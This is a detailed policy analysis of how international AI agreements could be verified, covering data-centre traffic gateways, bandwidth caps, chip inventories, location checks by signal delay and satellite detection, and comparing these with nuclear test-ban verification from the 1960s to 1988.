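*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an ICML paper, estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and describes the design. The device sits where traffic enters and leaves the cluster, and processes the traffic after the operator has decrypted it. It hashes the contents, rewrites parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message, such as port numbers, and evens out the timing.

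The new values have to be unpredictable, or an outsider could guess them and hijack a connection. They also can't come from one side alone, since that side could use them to send messages. The prover and verifier therefore generate them together, using a "coin-flip" protocol that neither can steer.

The paper specifies a design and assesses its feasibility, so its performance figures are requirements still to be met. The design should suit sites with around 100,000 AI chips and handle millions of packets a second, the minimum for one ordinary 100-gigabit link. Storage could also be a burden, because streaming an answer can add about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. At that rate, a site sending out a trillion tokens a day would have to store 200 terabytes of overhead a day, or 18 petabytes over three months, unless it sent several tokens at a time.

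A prototype could test how many bits per second of secret data a red team could get past the gateway while controlling the servers. The trial would not cover a researcher who memorised the results of hidden work and walked out with them.

### Problems that Plan A leaves open

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would first restrict monitored data centres to inference and later allow verified training. Several of its methods depend on unresolved engineering questions.

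One method is to remove the fast network that lets racks train a model together and to cap the traffic on the network that remains. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. But training can work with much less communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed each update by a factor of 146 and sent one only every 30 steps. If that worked for the trillion-parameter model, with steps of ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then transmit for about 46. Training would be about ten times slower but still feasible.

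The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that 0.1 per cent of the world's compute would escape monitoring. Training on the monitored chips would have to be about 1,000 times slower to make them no more useful to a cheat than the unmonitored ones. No one knows whether compression works as well across thousands of racks, and a trial with one rack can't test this. The cap on traffic also causes trouble for honest users, because generating or analysing video takes far more traffic than text.

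Regular memory wipes would make slow training even harder by destroying whatever a rack had accumulated. To prove a wipe, the prover fills the memory with data that it could produce only by using all the space, and the verifier requests random pieces of it within a time limit. In an early test by Amodo, this took about 24 hours for a rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, in spare areas of the storage drives. At that speed, a rack wiped every day would have no time for other work. Keeping the drives outside the rack might cut the time to about 43 minutes, and one rack is enough to test this.

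No general procedure can classify every possible program as training or not, so Plan A would allow only approved code and weights. A verifier who can't inspect the program needs a sign of training that is visible from outside, and one candidate is the amount of data needed to reproduce the computation. A genuine answer to a million-token request should be reproducible from the approved model and about 2 megabytes of input, while reproducing one step of a large training run could take 10 to 20 terabytes. But an operator would try to split the training into pieces small enough to pass, and researchers are still working out how far that could go.

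Plan A also treats zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation, although proving only a sample of the records may reduce it to a tolerable amount. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a proof system for inference, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. The proofs would still not show what the chips' spare capacity was used for. Chips generating text often run at less than half their peak arithmetic speed, and filling the remaining capacity with pointless calculations to block other work could badly slow the text generation.

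Whether to start with inference is disputed. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to that approach. Verifying training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits. Amodo's rack relies on DiFR, which checks inference, so a good result there would support a ban on training at monitored sites but do little to support a cap on the size of training runs.

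### What a trial should report

No agreement has set pass marks for this equipment, so the failures in the table are suggestions. The people running a trial should set their own criteria for failure before it begins, since almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

| Quantity | What to report | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | Share of planted violations found, by size and method | A method of hiding a job above the stated size that works repeatedly |
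| False alarms | Alarms per million checks of honest work, with causes | More alarms than the investigators can resolve |
| Slowdown and cost | Lost output, and price as a share of the monitored hardware | A price above 10 per cent, or a slowdown above 5 per cent |
| Information leaked | Bits a second escaping by each route | A tester recovers a secret planted in the system |
| Time to install | Working hours per server, including inspection | A full site would take longer than the agreement allows |

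A detection rate is hard to interpret without the size of the violation. One GPU is 6 per cent of Lucid's testbed, but 6 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips. With no misses, a trial would need 59 planted violations to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is above 95 per cent. But if the red team finds a trick that always evades detection, the detection rate against an operator who knows it is zero, however high the average.

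The 10 per cent limit on price is Cankaya's upper target. Leaks need testing in both directions, because the operator may smuggle results out and the verifier may try to learn the operator's secrets. Planting a random key and asking each side's specialists to extract it shows whether those specialists can, though others might succeed where they fail.

Installation time may determine how long a treaty keeps data centres shut. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, points out that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Installing the equipment would let them reopen. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If fitting and inspecting the equipment took two hours per server, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would need 63 working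 days, assuming the factory had already made all the parts.

### Resolving false alarms

Suppose a test wrongly fails an accurate record once in 10,000 checks, and the verifier runs it a million times a day. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day. If ten records are false and the test catches them all, only 10 of that day's roughly 110 alarms are genuine. The daily number of false alarms would vary by about ten through chance, so the verifier could not detect the cheating by counting alarms.

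Continuous monitors have the same difficulty. One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one GPU, but at that rate separate monitors on 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour. Kimpson's rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower, but at any plausible rate there would be too many alarms to handle without combining or filtering them.

If errors were random, repeating the failed checks with a second test that had the same error rate would cut false alarms from 100 a day to one every 100 days. But many errors will not be random. If the operator recorded the wrong software version, for example, an honest operator will fail the check every time. Cankaya's exact matching makes each check pass or fail, which removes arguments about rounding but also makes every such clerical mistake look like a violation.

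The operator will then want to correct the record. Unlimited corrections would let a cheating operator try one explanation after another until one passed, so the two sides have to agree on a limit. They also have to agree on how long the operator has to make corrections, who may examine the machine, and what happens if the cause remains unknown. Examining the machine may also expose code that the recomputation was designed to protect.

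The trial should include these rules because they change its results. A test that looks accurate may become useless once investigators start excusing failures, while one that raises many false alarms may be good enough if a quick second check clears most of them. The organisers could plant both honest faults and real violations, then ask investigators to sort them without knowing which were which. If an operator could reliably pass off cheating as a broken cable, the system would have failed even if every sensor had worked.

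### From one rack to 100,000 chips

Over the full 18 months, Lucid's 16 GPUs could run for about 210,000 GPU-hours. A site with 100,000 chips reaches that total in a little over two hours. A fault that occurred several times a day at the large site might therefore never appear in the trial, so equipment that raised no false alarms during testing could still raise them regularly at full scale. Lucid acknowledges that the step from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved and that the testbed is not a treaty-grade system.

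A large site is also less uniform. Lucid's power estimate will be calibrated on H100s, and each new type of chip would need its own calibration. DiFR is already worse at detecting subtle changes when honest providers mix two types of chip. Operators update software at different times in different halls, so a verifier would have to keep many working combinations of hardware and software or give up on exact matches for some records.

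Traffic between buildings is a different problem because a company may spread one job over several halls, and internal links can carry far more data than the answers sent to customers. *Fingerprinting* expects that a large site would use many smaller devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips, instead of one at the entrance. Someone would then have to confirm that no cable bypasses any of them. Lucid considers the hardest parts of scaling up to be the number of devices and confirming that they are properly installed.

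Maintenance makes that assurance temporary. If each chip needed attention once every three years, technicians would open about 90 servers a day at the large site, compared with about one every ten weeks in Lucid's testbed. Each visit is a chance to move a cable or swap a component. Guards can watch a repair in a room with two servers, but at 90 a day the site would need a routine that prevented unsupervised access without stopping repairs. A pilot could rehearse this routine by deliberately replacing parts far more often than they fail.

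The hardest condition to reproduce is an operator who badly wants to cheat. Lucid's host has volunteered, and the red team will have a contract, a deadline and a few machines to practise on. A government that believed a hidden training run would decide a contest with its rival could spend years on the problem, recruit the equipment's designers and conceal any weakness it found. Offering larger rewards for successful attacks and giving the testers full designs and free access to the building would narrow this gap. If a hired team could defeat the system in a few months, a state certainly could too. Surviving the test would justify a larger trial with more chips and better-funded attackers.

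## Finding compute that was never declared

Everyone involved in Lucid's trial can see that it has 16 GPUs. At a real site, the verifier starts from a list the prover wrote, and taps, sensors and sampled records cannot detect chips missing from that list. A state could declare 100,000 H100s and pass every check while keeping another 32,000 in a secret building, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three months.

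Baker and colleagues distinguish chips hidden inside a known data centre from a data centre that nobody has reported. At a known data centre, a company might leave a few racks off its declaration or list them as storage servers, but inspectors already have access to the building and can search it. The verifier has to locate an unreported site before it can count the chips there.

Researchers can trace most AI chips to an owner, but not to a building. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its survey of large sites has located the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the world total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.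 Further tracing might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 50 times as many as in the AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate, in which 0.1 per cent of the world's compute escapes monitoring.

### Building an inventory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and new training methods increasingly let several small sites work as one. Chip production, by contrast, depends on very few companies. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

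If a verifier could watch those factories, it could compare what they made with what inspectors found:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips confirmed destroyed

Every figure in a chip count can be wrong. A factory could report working chips as rejects, and an owner could report them as scrapped, so inspectors would have to see the discarded chips. Sales records often don't identify the final user, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Small percentage errors also matter, since losing track of 2 per cent of a million H100s would leave 20,000 unaccounted for.

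Baker and colleagues propose verifying the owners and locations of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and might exempt anyone with only a few chips. For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to start, in which owners declare their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras then monitor for chips leaving the building. This requires no new technology but does require access to every site.

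Baker and colleagues want chip identifiers that are hard to fake, because someone could move a label with a serial number to another chip. Inspectors can reduce recounting by sealing each server in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering once they have counted its chips, then opening only a random sample of enclosures on later visits. The cameras need similar protection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses tamper-evident ones at nuclear sites.

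The IAEA compares nuclear facilities with their plans and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could do the same at data centres, since a camera at the door doesn't help if the building has a room they have never seen. They should also compare the electricity supply and cooling with the declared number of chips. If a building has twice the cooling it needs, the owner may be planning to add racks, but should be able to show where they will go.

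### Counting one building twice

A pilot could test these methods at a single data centre by having two teams count the chips separately. One team might start from invoices and serial numbers, while the other walks through the halls and opens servers. The teams should pick entries from the owner's list and look for those chips, which reveals any that have left the building. They should also pick chips from the racks and look for them on the list, which reveals any that the owner never declared.

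The overlap between the two counts gives an estimate of how many chips both teams missed. If the first team finds n₁ chips, the second finds n₂, and m chips appear in both counts, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the first team finds 9,700 chips and the second finds 9,800, with 9,506 in common. The second team found 98 per cent of the first team's chips, so its 9,800 chips are probably about 98 per cent of the total, which would make the total about 10,000. Together the teams found 9,994 different chips, so there are probably about six that neither team found.

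This calculation assumes that a chip one team misses is no harder than any other for the second team to find. A locked room breaks that assumption, because both teams would miss everything in it and their counts could still agree perfectly. The organisers should therefore hide some servers and see which teams find them. Fifty servers with eight H100s each would add 4 per cent to a site with 10,000 chips. A power estimate with the 10 per cent margin that Lucid is aiming for could easily miss them, so the teams would have to search for them.

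A second count a few weeks later would test the seals and cameras. By then, technicians will have replaced faulty chips and sent some away for repair. If the teams can't match every change to a record, the inventory will become less accurate each month, however good the first count was.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Verifiers can also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place, which specialists call a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

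distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a landmark sends a request over fibre and gets the chip's reply two milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the area. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually well below this maximum.

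The method could cover the world with fewer than 500 landmarks, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and Nvidia could add it to existing chips by updating their built-in software. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a US bill requiring location checks on advanced chips, gives the method's median accuracy as about 60 miles (97 kilometres). The Center for AI Safety, another supporter, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Any of these would usually identify the right country, although a chip that seems to be in Singapore might be across the strait in Malaysia. Even 20 miles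 is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in a cheap computer at the permitted address and move the chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

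CSET's researchers still prefer signal delay to the alternatives. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, about a study that compared signal delay with in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, including GPS. The study found that only signal delay and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay, though CSET would use them to follow up suspicious results.

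CSET is concerned with smuggling, which might also supply a hidden data centre with chips. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much compute as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim is to combat smuggling and diversion. The requirement is a considerable change from a year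 earlier, when Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described the technology as an optional update.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, or about half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, some of which come from other manufacturers. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chip models it will cover or explained what happens to companies that refuse. The tool depends on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Most of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were probably older.

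A location tool can't find a chip that never replies. A missing reply is suspicious only if the verifier has a list of chips that should reply, so remote checks can supplement an inventory but not replace it. They also don't show who is using a chip, which matters because a company in Malaysia can rent its machines to a customer in China. Fleet Intelligence has a further problem as a treaty tool, because China would be relying on software from an American company and the United States would learn nothing from it about chips made by Huawei.

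### What outsiders can see

If the inventory has gaps, the verifier has to look for the missing chips from outside. Figures in *How to Catch a GPU* show that smaller data centres have less distinctive physical signs.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an aerial or satellite image shows | What could draw similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 known data centres draw this much or more, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
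| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores and thousands of data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

Satellites are the most useful of these methods because they need no cooperation from the state under observation. In a test, one program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The evidence for a detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from this analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Infrared images can also show waste heat. Aircraft and drones capture finer detail but need permission to fly over the site.

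Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a lot of power day and night, but the verifier needs the electricity company's help, and the owner can avoid the records by generating power on site. Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment of an underground facility, but they have to be nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

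Customs records show shipments, so their usefulness depends more on the size of the consignment than on the size of the building. The US Commerce Department combines trade and licensing data with intelligence, industry tips and overseas checks. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but estimates of the total are uncertain because they have to account for schemes nobody has detected.

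Whistleblowers can expose a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse. Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, compared with 18 per cent for 20 people. A government would choose those 20 for their loyalty and keep them under surveillance, so the real chance might be lower. The number of people required may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

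Hiding a site from one method can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues note that building a data centre underwater to escape satellites might require one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee might reveal the project. But all these methods produce suspicions that inspectors would have to confirm or dismiss by visiting. The states would then need to agree on how many visits to allow, which American and Soviet negotiators failed to do for a nuclear test ban in 1963.

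### How small a site matters

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold Anthropic recommends, in about a month. Satellites can reliably find sites of roughly that size or larger, but only if nobody has tried to conceal them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a state making a serious effort might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

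Some proposals would regulate much smaller facilities. The strictest of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would start monitoring at 16 H100s, or two servers. No outside method could realistically find every pair of servers in a large country, so such a rule would depend almost entirely on the inventory and on people willing to report violations.

Splitting a project between buildings makes it harder to find. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would look like ten supermarkets, but together they could do much of the work of one large data centre if training can work over slow connections. A verifier that searches only for buildings above a certain size could therefore miss a violation whose combined size is far above that limit.

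### The dispute over feasibility

Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They suggest that monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that training works almost as well across scattered sites as in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

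They are more optimistic about politics. Their timetable depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it and open their data centres. To find undeclared sites, they rely partly on satellites and espionage, which they expect to limit what a state can leave out of its declaration without being caught. The five-year estimate is most convincing for the question they study in most detail, whether a state can show that its known machines follow the rules without revealing its secrets.

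*How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic. It assumes that problem is already solved, with states able to control known sites and track every new chip from the factory. Even then, it concludes, finding existing chips becomes intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Baker and colleagues also consider existing chips a challenge, but think inspectors might be able to verify the owners and locations of many of them retrospectively.

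These positions are compatible, since a state could have excellent monitoring at every declared site and still not know what its rival had bought before counting began. How much this matters depends partly on whether the hidden stock loses importance over time. If states tracked all new chips and the world's total doubled each year, a hidden million would fall from 5 per cent of the total to about 1 per cent in two years, even if none of them wore out. But at the rates of algorithmic progress estimated by Epoch AI and others, the same chips could, over the same two years, come to do the work of 6 to 36 times as many if their owner had access to the new methods.

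Every chip that goes untracked is one more that inspectors will later have to trace through old invoices. Harack and colleagues recommend that states expand their tracking of AI chips and chip-making equipment now, alone or in small groups. A state can start at home without a treaty, and the tracking would still have some value even if the more ambitious monitoring devices took much longer than five years.

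## How arms control tested its measurements

Nuclear negotiators also argued for years over how many suspicious sites inspectors could visit, without trying out a visit together. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect most tests above ground, but seismometer readings did not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

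### Three inspections or seven

According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, revived it after the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy replied, in a letter published by The American Presidency Project, that the United States had already lowered its request from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

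Seven inspections would have been better than three, but still not many. Suppose seismometers left 50 Soviet tremors a year unexplained, and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay that draws lessons for AI agreements, calls both three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*).

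Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the location of Soviet earthquakes could end the dispute. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* noted that about three-quarters of them occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. It proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, with at most four in any year, plus ten in the Kuriles alone, with at most three in any year. Khrushchev would have kept an average of three a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could have made up to seven inspections in a single year.

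The governments also disagreed over the number of automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union again offered three, and the United States again wanted seven. Wiesner thought these "black boxes" would add so little that the United States could accept three or give them up altogether.

In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a test ban that excluded underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which did not require inspectors to verify. The two sides never ran a joint trial inspection, which might have shown what inspectors could detect and how much sensitive information a visit would reveal.

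### Vela

The United States was already funding research on the seismic problem through the Vela programme, run by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) dates the programme to September 1959. It aimed to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes and develop techniques for on-site inspection. Bates (1962), who worked on test detection at ARPA, described the underground branch, Vela Uniform, as the first full national effort to develop a technology for arms control. Its yearly budget soon rose from $10 million to about $66 million, and by 1970 ARPA had spent $202 million on seismology.

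Part of Vela's money paid for arrays, groups of seismometers whose combined recordings make a faint signal stand out from the background. It also paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs. DARPA's *Vela* describes this network and the satellites that monitored the atmosphere and space for explosions. The first pair went up in October 1963, a few days after the treaty came into force.

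The programme also set off explosions of known size to see how its instruments would record them. In 1965 an 80-kiloton test called Long Shot, on an Alaskan island, produced such strong seismic waves that a formula based on Nevada tests gave its size as 300 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Researchers in Mississippi tested whether a country could muffle an explosion. In 1964 they exploded a 5.3-kiloton device in a salt deposit, and in 1966 they exploded a much smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity reduced the second explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about 70, an effect known as decoupling.

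American researchers designed these experiments and chose what to measure, so the results could not settle a dispute with Moscow. But the experiments showed that the same explosion looks larger in some kinds of rock than in others, and that a large cavity can hide a small test. Later trials had to deal with both problems.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what seismometers could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the US defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored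 any of these limits.

To estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, seismologists first measure the height of the waves at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude, M, into a yield in kilotons, q, using

M = A + B log₁₀ q + bias correction

A and B are estimated from explosions of known yield. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield.

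The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so the figures in this example are illustrative. If B is 0.75 and Soviet signals are 0.3 magnitudes stronger, an uncorrected estimate is 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, times the true yield. With half of the correction, a legal test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at 238 kilotons. In 1977, scientific reviewers for the US Air Force's monitoring centre recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

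Each estimate also had a random error. Officials described seismic methods as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would register as 150 or less only about one time in 40, and that a state planning to cheat couldn't know in advance which way the error would go. A series of violations would be especially risky, because averaging ten tests of the same size reduces a random error from a factor of two to a factor of about 1.25, although averaging doesn't remove the error from a mistaken correction for the rock.

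Compliant tests with yields near the 150-kiloton limit would be measured above it about half the time. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

Under the original treaty, each country would, after ratification, tell the other the yields of two tests in each distinct geological area, which would show how large the correction should be. But the US Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the measurements. The countries therefore did not exchange yield data, which would have improved the measurements, until June 1988.

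### Scientists build their own stations

The next trial came from outside government. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify a halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that independent scientists put seismometers around both countries' test sites.

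In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls how much depended on people taking risks. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 without all the permissions he needed, and he never got them. Three American foundations gave half a million dollars each. When the team reached Moscow in July with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let it travel to the test area in Kazakhstan. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that the research did not need to record nuclear tests, and the Americans set up their first instruments about 180 kilometres from the test site.

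During the Soviet testing halt, the three stations had no nuclear tests to record, but they could still measure background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock. When Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size, instruments 255 kilometres away clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tons.

The Soviet scientists' return visit took longer to arrange. Cochran says the Pentagon would not allow them visas for the Nevada stations unless they listened to a presentation on CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring yields. They eventually came, and the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* records that the scientists detonated ten tons of TNT beneath Nevada's Black Rock Desert on 29 April 1988.

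The project showed that the Soviet Union would allow American instruments on its territory, which had been in doubt, but it did not prove that seismometers could catch a determined cheat. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official stations there. The White House refused, but still complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet soil. A group of American universities and the US Geological Survey reached their own agreement with the Soviet Academy in April 1988, and their network was eventually to have about 20 stations in the former Soviet Union.

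### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site instead, using CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Electronics on the surface track the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. Analysts work out the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

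The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. That claim rested on four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole. Van der Vink and Paine list several ways to go wrong:

- **Distance.** The estimated yield depends on roughly the cube of the distance between the device and the cable. If the true distance is ten metres, an error of one metre changes the estimate by about a third, or 50 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.
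- **The container.** If the device sits at one end of its canister, energy rushes towards the other end, and the apparent yield can change by a factor of three or four.
- **The choice of data.** For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, measurements over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. Narrowing the window to 3.7 milliseconds gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience of similar tests to know which window to use.

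Seismic methods could also do better than a factor of two. A station records several kinds of wave, and if their errors are independent, combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine expected an accuracy close to that of CORRTEX if there were stations inside the Soviet Union and explosions of known yield to correct for the effect of the rock. A congressional study reached the same conclusion in 1988.

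At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both approaches on real nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site. They first had to settle which methods both would accept for verifying the 1974 treaty. Delegations toured each other's sites in January 1988 to gather technical information, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site* reported. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow that May.

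Each country then had to let a rival's weapons scientists work at one of its most secret sites for weeks. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that by early summer 34 American technicians were working there and six Soviet scientists had attended three other tests in Nevada. Troy Wade, one of the American officials, recalls in UNLV's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the Soviet visitors caused tension among the workers in Nevada and that both delegations included intelligence agents.

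The Nevada explosion, on 17 August 1988, cost $25 million and served only to test the monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Before either explosion, the Americans received the yields of past Soviet tests and rock samples from the Soviet site, neither of which they had been given before.

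| Explosion | Method | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | CORRTEX, in two holes | About 155 and 163 |
| Nevada, 17 August | Soviet distant seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Seismic, from two types of wave | 113 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Cable measurements on site | Very close to 113 |

The Nevada figures come from press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. They were embarrassing because the United States' preferred method appeared to show that it had broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS said that the "unreliable" Soviet seismic stations had measured the 140 kilotons that the Americans planned. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the limit. That could be true despite the reading of 163 kilotons, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 the true yield could have been as low as 125.

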